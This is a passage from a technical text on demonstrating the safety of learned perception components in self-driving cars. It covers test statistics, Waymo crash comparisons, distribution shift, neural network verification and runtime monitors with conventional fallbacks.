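The braking system needs a shorter test because it seldom has to act. Assume that once in every 1,000 hours a car meets a pedestrian whom it will hit unless the system brakes, and that the criterion is one missed encounter in 10 million hours. A car would have 10,000 such encounters in that time, so the permitted miss probability is 1 in 10,000, and the formula gives a test of 29,956 encounters without a miss.

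Those encounters would take 30 million hours to come up in ordinary traffic, but 2,500 hours on a test track at five minutes each. This shortcut requires knowing how often the encounters happen in real traffic. If they happen every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the permitted probability drops to 1 in 100,000 and the test grows to 300,000 encounters.

The staged encounters must also resemble a random sample of real ones, because 30,000 runs with the same dummy in the same coat would provide little more evidence than a single run.

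A test that is large enough for pedestrians overall may be too small for a subgroup. If 5% of the pedestrians are children, 30,000 encounters include 1,500 children. Even if the system misses none of them, the testers can only claim a miss rate below 1 in 500 for children. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 encounters with children.

Ghost braking is harder to test for, because it isn't a response to a rare demand that testers can stage. Showing that it happens less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours of driving without it. A carmaker could collect those hours by installing the detector, disconnected from the brakes, in 100,000 customers' cars and recording when it would have braked during 300 hours of driving in each.

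### Errors per image and failures per hour

The National Academies committee makes the task look much harder than this. On ImageNet, it writes, an error rate of 5% is considered excellent, while critical subsystems built with current techniques can have failure rates below $10^{-9}$. It calls the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. (The accuracy that it gives for such systems, 99.99999999%, would actually be a failure rate of $10^{-10}$.)

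The committee gives no unit for the $10^{-9}$ figure, but it matches the strictest limit that IEC 61508 sets for dangerous failures per hour. The 5% figure is errors per image, so calculating the gap between the two requires knowing how image errors lead to accidents.

SMIRK's camera produces 36,000 images an hour. If every wrong answer were a failure, a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 failures an hour, and the gap would be even wider than the committee thought. But almost none of those images show a person in danger, and when one does, the detector gets several chances. Suppose it has ten images in which to notice the pedestrian, and one detection is enough. If it misses 5% of images and its errors are independent, the probability of missing all ten is

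$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

which is a billion times better than the permitted 1 in 10,000.

The errors aren't independent, because successive images show the same person in the same coat against the same background. In Yang and Wang's simulator, low sun made a pedestrian disappear from the output for 12 images in a row. If errors were independent and occurred in 5% of images, a detector would miss a pedestrian in all 12 images of a given run about twice in $10^{16}$ tries. At the other extreme, a detector could miss the same 5% of pedestrians in every image and never miss the rest. It would be right on 95% of images of pedestrians, but it would miss one encounter in 20, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

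A detector with 95% image accuracy could therefore miss anywhere from one encounter in 20 to one in ten trillion, so that figure is almost no help in judging whether the braking system is acceptable. Testers have to count encounters instead of images. Burton suggests that developers specify both the average error rate and the largest number of successive errors they can tolerate. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" would also have to state the distance and how much of the person is hidden.

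The committee's pessimism is still partly justified. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 throughout an encounter, the system misses ten times as many people as the criterion permits, but the image error rate rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who watched the image error rate might never notice the problem. The committee's practical advice is to design systems on the assumption that their perception will be wrong fairly often, and that advice doesn't depend on the comparison.

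### Counting what engineers already know

The $3/p$ rule leaves out what engineers knew before the test. They can include that knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior distribution, which is the probability they assign to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But assessors can rarely defend the exact shape of the prior, and after a test without failures the answer depends heavily on that shape.

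Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed for conventional safety-critical systems, requires an assessor to state only a belief they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence after the test.

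Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than the goal $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the limit that the test has to support. For a test without failures, the worst case puts all of $\theta$ at exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest only just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The required length is then approximately

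$$n = \frac{1}{p - \epsilon}\,\ln\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as the limit and a rate a hundred times lower as the goal. The last column of the table gives the result of the same formula for the braking system, with a goal of one miss in a million encounters.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Encounters without a miss |
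|---|---|---|
| Not used ($3/p$ rule) | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |

The test is a quarter as long as under the simple rule when earlier evidence is strong, and longer when it is weak. At a prior confidence of 95% the formula requires no testing, so the assessor must be able to justify that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from relatively simple safety subsystems around the learned components, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. It is hard to see what would justify even 90% confidence in a detector that has no such backup. The method therefore helps most where conventional safeguards already provide much of the protection.

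In another example, a single death raises the distance this method requires to 3.9 billion miles, three to sixteen times what the other methods require. No amount of driving can support a claim that the vehicle is safer than the goal, because the assessor never stated a belief about failure rates below that goal.

Both formulas assume that each mile or encounter is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where assessors doubt this. It shows that a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than none, because a run without failures may mean only that the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

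A developer can also gather the evidence in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have studied a policy in which the developer uses safe operation so far to make a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead, then expands only as far as that prediction supports. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), this limits the risk early on, when there is least evidence. The early passengers and pedestrians still face a risk that nobody has yet measured well.

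### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't pass their test, which requires unchanged cars to drive that far without a death. Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles, and it doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries.

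Waymo compares its crash rate, regardless of fault, with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The counts in the first three rows below follow from its published percentages. The standard 95% intervals reflect uncertainty in the Waymo counts but treat the human rate as exact, so they are too narrow.

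| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The top row is the least certain. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, for 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, also implies three serious crashes. At the human rate, the next 100 million miles would have produced about 20 more, but Waymo has counted none. Its cars may have done that well, or some recent serious crashes may be missing, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then.

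Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash significantly more common than with human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than with human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

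Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. Companies must report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers wouldn't, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22%, including the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas drove 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

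Both analyses show that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Adjusting for the streets is reasonable, since nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. But the size of the reduction depends on the adjustment, which Waymo's own researchers helped develop.

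Injuries have also fallen partly because driverless cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount to injuries. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the difference.

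Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none for Waymo in 50 million miles, but at their human rate that distance would produce only 1.1, so human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six, which suggests that there may soon be enough data to judge, although six is probably too high because the rate includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo still considers its mileage too small to report a separate figure for fatal crashes. There is also little independent evidence on people outside cars. The IIHS sample has one crash with a pedestrian, at 0.24 times the human rate (interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three with cyclists, at 1.19 times (interval 0.38 to 3.69). Both intervals are consistent with Waymo being either much safer or more dangerous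 than human drivers.

All of these rates are for one company. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but nobody can calculate its crash rate because it didn't publish its mileage. Companies don't have to publish this, and one with a poor record has little reason to. David Harkey, the institute's president, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

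The rates also describe a whole car, with several kinds of sensor, conventional software and remote staff who can advise it, so they don't show how often its pedestrian detector is wrong. They couldn't have justified the first release either, because Waymo had no driverless miles to count until the cars were on the road. Before releasing each new version, Waymo uses acceptance criteria and a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. It later checks that decision against the crash record.

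## When a measured failure rate does not hold in use

The 30,000 encounters in the previous section support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 only under two assumptions, which every statistical claim about a component depends on. Testers must draw the encounters from the operational profile, so that each kind is as common in the test as on the road, and the braking system must stay the same after the test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their constant failure rate describes a finished car in unchanging conditions, whereas developers usually keep updating cars while testing them.

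### Fog becomes ten times more common

Suppose that 1% of dangerous encounters happen in fog, and that the system misses 1 pedestrian in 200 in fog and 1 in 20,000 otherwise. Its overall miss rate just meets the limit:

$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{200} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The carmaker then starts selling the car in a region where 10% of encounters happen in fog:

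$$0.10 \times \frac{1}{200} + 0.90 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800}$$

The miss rate is now about five and a half times the limit, although the detector makes the same mistakes as before. Fog caused half of the misses even when it accounted for only 1% of encounters. The better a system handles ordinary encounters, the more its overall miss rate depends on the rare ones it handles badly.

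Testers who recorded the weather can recalculate the failure rate without new tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes such a method, which weights the test results for each class of situation by how likely that class is in use.

The new weights may also reveal that there is too little evidence about some conditions. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), which deals with conventional software, estimates the failure probability of a class as $1/(t+2)$ after $t$ tests without a failure. Suppose the testers staged 29,700 ordinary encounters and 300 in fog, and the system missed nobody. If 1% of encounters are in fog, the combined estimate is 6.6 misses per 100,000 encounters. If 10% are in fog, the estimate rises to 36, and the testers would need about 2,500 more fog encounters without a miss to bring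 it back to 6.6.

Developers could avoid depending on the mix of conditions by meeting the limit in each one separately, since the average failure rate can't exceed the rate in the worst condition. For this reason, the National Academies committee wants learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. But the testing required grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, make 1,024 combinations, and testing 30,000 encounters in each would take about 31 million encounters.

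### Counting missed people by weather and time of day

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimated how well YOLOv12, a recent object-detection network, performs in different situations. They trained it on BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving images, and ran it on the collection's 10,000 validation images. They counted how many of the labelled people it found in each combination of weather and time of day.

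| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

(The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that a tiny sample can't produce 0% or 100%.)

The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in foggy images at dawn or dusk. If fog became more common and there were ten times as many such people, the overall share would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. A distant, mostly hidden person also counts the same as one directly in front of the car, so the figure doesn't measure how often a car would hit somebody.

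A sample of 22 people can suggest a weakness but is too small to measure it precisely. If they are treated as independent observations, a 95% interval for the share found runs from about 8% to 45%, and it would be wider if several of them appeared in the same picture. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, they got the same 65.3% but with 21 times as much uncertainty by their measure, because they accounted for situations with little data and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

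The method requires each observation to be assigned to a situation. If a car estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, the method counts 0.8 of the observation towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. Wrong labels do more damage where data are scarce. In a test, deliberately labelling some clear-daytime results as foggy dawn made the detector look more reliable in fog. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it can still rate a detector as reliable after its performance has declined. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

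### Carrying a target from clear weather into rain

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested whether an error-rate target met in clear weather also holds in rain, using a detector that finds cars in lidar data. The detector combines four networks trained from different random seeds and discards a detection when a measure of the networks' uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The target was that, on average, no more than 1% of the accepted detections in a frame should be wrong. This limits phantom cars, which can cause ghost braking, but not missed cars.

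The researchers chose a threshold on recordings from one condition and used it unchanged in another. The paired conditions were near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. A statistical test then classified the target as met, not met or undecided. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the data and two measures of uncertainty.

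With a 1% limit, only one measure missed the target in all five divisions, and only after the move from nuScenes to KITTI, which also changed the detector. With a looser limit of 10%, at least one measure missed the target in at least four of the five divisions after the move to far objects, and the same was true after the move into rain. Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a move discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that reports almost nothing makes few false reports, so Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

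In rain, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17% at the looser limit. A standard score for how well the uncertainty measure separates right from wrong detections didn't get worse, so developers who watched only that score would have missed the change. Rain may not be the cause, because the rainy recordings were also made in different places and traffic.

These results treat every frame as independent, but consecutive nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars. When the researchers counted whole recordings, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, and none showed a failure. For each condition, the 1% limit requires 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 to test it, even if there are no wrong detections. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI's has 45. The experiment is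 therefore better evidence that the datasets were too small than that the target is not met in rain.

### Surprises that testing never sampled

Testing by condition covers only conditions that somebody has thought of. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. There might be 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles, or 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. If a kind turns up every $M$ miles on average, the probability of seeing it at least once in $T$ miles of testing is

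$$1 - e^{-T/M}$$

Suppose a self-driving car meets one surprise per million miles, and every kind of surprise is equally common. If there are 100 kinds, each has a 99.995% chance of appearing within a billion miles, so engineers who fix everything they see will probably have dealt with all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, the chance is only 1%. The engineers will have fixed about 1,000 kinds and improved the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare events together make up a large share of the total.

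Even with a heavy tail, a test in ordinary traffic measures the right rate for as long as conditions stay the same, because the car meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles in both cases. But a heavy tail defeats the plan to improve the car by fixing each problem as it appears. Staged tests also become less reliable, because testers can stage only what they think of. If one encounter in 10,000 involves something that no tester imagined and the system always misses it, those encounters alone bring the system up to its permitted miss rate, and 30,000 staged encounters would include none of them.

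Surprises can also affect many cars at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) mentions Halloween costumes, blizzards and clock changes. A fleet could have many accidents in one evening, before anyone has time to fix the cause.

Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is on real roads, and Koopman put a question mark after the term on his slide. He is more definite in the later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that there are too many rare cases to catch them all, and that making the remaining risk acceptable could easily take another decade, if it is possible. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, since its cars face the same tail. But the cars have remote staff to help them, and they haven't driven far enough to settle the question for deaths.

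### Evidence from an earlier version

Littlewood's rule of counting only the time since the last change makes it hard for a company that updates often to gather enough evidence. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a version that lasted a month would accumulate about 17 million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million.

Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence to carry over from the old software to the new. They treat an update as a change from one unknown failure rate to another, and ask what an assessor can justifiably believe about how the two rates are related. In a simple version, an assessor who is 95% sure that the old software meets the failure-rate limit, and 99% sure that the new software is no worse, can be at least 94% sure that the new software meets it. After ten such updates without further testing, that minimum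 falls to 85%.

The 99% is difficult to justify for a retrained detector, because nobody can trace in detail what the retraining changed. It is easier to justify for a whole car if a conventional safeguard prevents most of the accidents and the update does not change that safeguard. Even then, Zhao and colleagues note, the safeguard has to catch different mistakes once the network changes.

Developers can also replay recorded encounters through the new detector. If they kept those recordings out of training, the replay provides new evidence about the detector with little effort. But if they keep adjusting the detector until it passes the same recordings, they fit it to those recordings. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the same problem in simulation as the "pesticide paradox", where repeated testing leaves only the bugs that the tests can't find. *Efficient Black box Assessment of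 Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends changing the test scenarios as the driving software changes.

### An attacker chooses the inputs

All of these failure rates are averages over encounters that nobody arranged. If somebody attacks a share $q$ of encounters and succeeds with probability $s$, a natural miss rate of $p$ becomes

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,s$$

Suppose someone designs a jacket whose pattern always hides the wearer from the detector, so that $s$ is 1. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears it, the miss rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If one in 1,000 wears it, the miss rate rises to 11 in 10,000.

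Tests on natural encounters can't measure $q$ or $s$. The share $q$ depends on what people want to do, and it can jump within days because attackers repeat whatever works. Tests under attack, like those behind the RobustBench rankings, give some indication of $s$, but they cover only one kind of alteration up to a fixed size, and a jacket is a different kind. Developers therefore need a separate argument about security alongside the natural failure rate. If nobody has a reason to attack the system, $q$ is zero and the natural failure rate still applies.

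### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

If a car could detect that it had left the conditions it was tested in, it could slow down or stop. The measured failure rate would then have to hold only for driving within those conditions. The National Academies committee's revised V-model includes two detectors that would serve this purpose, one for unfamiliar objects and one for leaving the operating domain.

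Engineers test a detector for unfamiliar objects by leaving some kinds of object out of its training and counting how many of those objects it flags. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar object, the braking system would miss half of these, and the car handles every flagged encounter safely. Without the detector, unfamiliar objects cause 5 misses in 10,000 encounters. If the detector flags 95% of them, as it might in the engineers' test, the figure falls to 0.25, which leaves room under the limit. If it flags only half of them on real roads, the figure is 2.5, which exceeds the limit.

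Whether the system is acceptable therefore depends on whether the objects the engineers held out resemble the unexpected ones it will meet in use. The committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. The same applies to a detector that flags when the system has left its operating domain, although the committee thinks independent test teams make the assumption safer there. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, reports major improvements in detecting unusual images but adds that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

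False alarms limit how sensitive these detectors can be. SMIRK processes 36,000 images an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

An alarm also helps only if the car has a safe response. Robotaxis can ask a remote assistant for help, but emergency braking allows less than four seconds, and Koopman estimates that the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. He also warns that learned components tend to be overconfident in exactly the cases where the car should ask for help.

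### Monitoring after release

Once cars are on the road, their makers can compare the real conditions with the assumed ones. If they relied on accidents alone, they would be slow to notice a change. Suppose that 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and have one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours. At the permitted rate, the fleet fails to detect a pedestrian about once every 100 days. After the change in fog, this happens about every 18 days, so several people might be hit before the makers could be confident that the rate had risen.

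Dietterich therefore suggests counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are hard to see in the data. A car may record that it stayed two metres from a pedestrian, as required, but only because she jumped out of its way. To count this as a near miss, engineers have to work out what would have happened if she had stayed put.

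If a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been necessary or it may have been a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Kizito Salako and Rabiu Muhammad, describes how engineers can use recorded data to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, though the answer then depends on their simulation. Salako and Muhammad also studied records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, and found that assessors who tried to use such records cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

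Monitoring can show a company which problems to fix, but the fix may not work. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success.

### Inspecting the design of conventional software

The failure rate of conventional software also depends on its operational profile. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) says it is difficult, if not impossible, to know a program's exact profile before its release. Ariane 5's alignment software failed when its inputs changed, and the IBM systems that Littlewood cited had many faults that were each rarely triggered. An attacker who finds a security flaw can trigger it every time, even if ordinary use would rarely do so.

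Engineers can sometimes work out from a design how much harm a change in conditions could do, before they have any failure data. For example, the formula for a car's stopping distance contains speed, delay and deceleration. A wet road will make the answer wrong because it reduces deceleration, but fog won't, because visibility isn't in the formula. If wet roads go from 1% of encounters to 10%, this mistake can affect at most 10% of encounters, and engineers can calculate how many metres too late the car will brake at each speed. If they update the delay, they can show that the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

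This advantage shrinks as programs grow, and it depends on someone inspecting the program, which apparently nobody did for Ariane 5. Still, Koopman lists the lack of "design insight" and the lack of requirements as the two problems that machine learning creates for traditional validation. Engineers can't tell from the detector's parameters whether fog, a yellow raincoat or a new camera will affect it, so they have to think of each one and test it.

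## Mathematical proof and conventional safeguards around a learned component

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof covers every input in a region, including inputs that nobody thought of. Researchers can already produce such proofs for some neural networks, and the best-studied example comes from aviation.

### Forty-five networks that advise aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and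 the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove that certain bad advice was impossible. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching head-on, with both aircraft flying very fast. This must hold for every combination of the five numbers that fits the description.

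### How a verifier covers every input

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input inside the region that produces the forbidden output. Showing that none exists proves the property.

The tiny network from the discussion of branch coverage is enough to show the method. One neuron computes $x - y$, the other computes $y - x$, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the program reports a pedestrian if the sum of the two outputs is above 1. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, and that a report is forbidden. The verifier can start with rough limits. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed 2. That doesn't settle the question, so the verifier splits it into two cases:

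1. If $x \ge y$, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is $x - y$. A sum above 1 would require $x$ to be above 1 or $y$ to be below 0, and neither is allowed.
2. If $x < y$, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is $y - x$, which can't exceed 1 for the same reason.

Neither case has a counterexample, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs. If $x$ could go up to 3, the verifier would return a counterexample such as $x = 3$, $y = 0$.

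Splitting works because a neuron of this kind, called a ReLU, has only two states. It either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard method called the simplex algorithm can determine whether they have a solution in the region. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

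Reluplex avoids splitting on most neurons. It first finds values that satisfy the linear equations while ignoring the rule that sets negative results to zero, then repairs the neurons that break the rule one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each neuron's value, because a neuron whose value can't be negative anywhere in the region needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the limits settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

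Reluplex tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens, for a total of 171 checks. It proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The head-on property held for all 42 networks it applied to, and checking it took about 11 minutes per network.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were for a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks broke this rule because they tend to repeat their previous advice. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault in those cases was in the property. The proofs also don't cover inputs outside their regions. At the speeds in the head-on property, the two aircraft would meet within a second, so that proof shows that the networks detect an extreme danger but doesn't show that they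 prevent collisions.

### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between 13 verification tools. The ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, are still among the test problems. The largest network is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many. Some of the 18 questions about it concern changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the picture. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing, so VGGNet16's inclusion does not mean that tools can reliably verify networks of its size.

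A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If a tool wrongly claims a proof, they find out only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, did most of the work on vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months. Vibecheck may well be correct, but anyone using its proofs in a safety case would need separate evidence that it is.

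### No formula for a pedestrian

The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and because of the grounding problem nobody can describe a pedestrian with inequalities on pixel values. No increase in the verifier's speed would help, because there would still be no property for it to prove.

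Researchers who verify image networks usually prove a property called local robustness. They take one labelled photograph, allow each pixel value to change by a small amount, and show that the network's answer stays the same. For a greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels, changes of at most one shade per pixel produce about $10^{47}$ pictures, which is far more than anyone could test, but they all look alike. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step further to the left. It also depends on a person having labelled the photograph correctly.

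A network can also be robust without being accurate. One that answered "no pedestrian" to every input would be perfectly robust. Two of the networks in the competition correctly classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered pictures, and proving them robust would not improve that. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International write in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) that perception networks are too large and complex for these methods and also lack formal specifications.

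One of the competition's problems offers a partial way around this. A generator network receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, so a verifier can check that the estimate stays close to the distance the generator received. This property concerns the meaning of the image. However, the generator is itself a learned component, and the proof covers only images that it can draw. If it never draws a vehicle in fog, the proof does not cover fog.

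### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making proof the basis of AI safety in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

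For emergency braking, the specification is fairly easy to write. The car must not hit anyone. The world model is much harder, because it would have to describe not only the car's dynamics but also how people look to a camera in every kind of clothing, posture and weather. Without that description, the proof would not cover the detector's mistakes.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) dismisses such proposals in one sentence as speculative. It gives a fuller reason when it discusses AI systems that reason by logical deduction. Such a system can draw valid conclusions from its premises, but the premises may come from an informal, unvalidated model of the world.

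Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could reply that every proof about conventional software also depends on a description of the world, and engineers still find those proofs useful. This reply is good when the description consists of well-tested physics, as it largely does for ACAS Xu. It is much weaker for a model of what pedestrians look like, because developers would have to build that model from examples and test it statistically, which would leave the proof subject to the uncertainty it was meant to remove.

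### A monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers can also leave the learned component unproven and put a runtime monitor around it. Suppose a learned component flies a drone that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position. If the drone gets too close to the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over and stops the drone.

The monitor needs a rule for when to take over. A drone that flies at 20 m/s, takes half a second to respond and slows at 4 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop, according to the stopping-distance formula for cars. If its measured position can be wrong by up to 10 metres, the monitor must take over at least 70 metres before the boundary. Engineers can review this calculation, test it and perhaps prove it. They don't need to know anything about the learned component, because the drone stays inside the boundary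 whatever the component does.

This works because the monitor can measure everything it needs without machine learning, and because the drone can go to a safe state. Where neither is true, engineers can sometimes change the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with other traffic but not if it runs on an isolated track.

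### Bloomfield and Rushby's position

The drone is the model for what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective. They argue that dangerous systems must achieve failure rates too low for testing alone to demonstrate, so the remaining confidence has to come from understanding how the critical parts work. Nobody understands a learned component well enough for that, because its developers arrived at its behaviour by experiment. Engineers should therefore trust it as little as possible and rely instead on simpler components that they understand to guard it.

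Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the learned component itself reliable through better training, analysis and testing. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) summarises the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and argues for the second. They don't present their approach as new. Engineers already used similar methods when they had to build bought-in software of unknown quality into critical systems.

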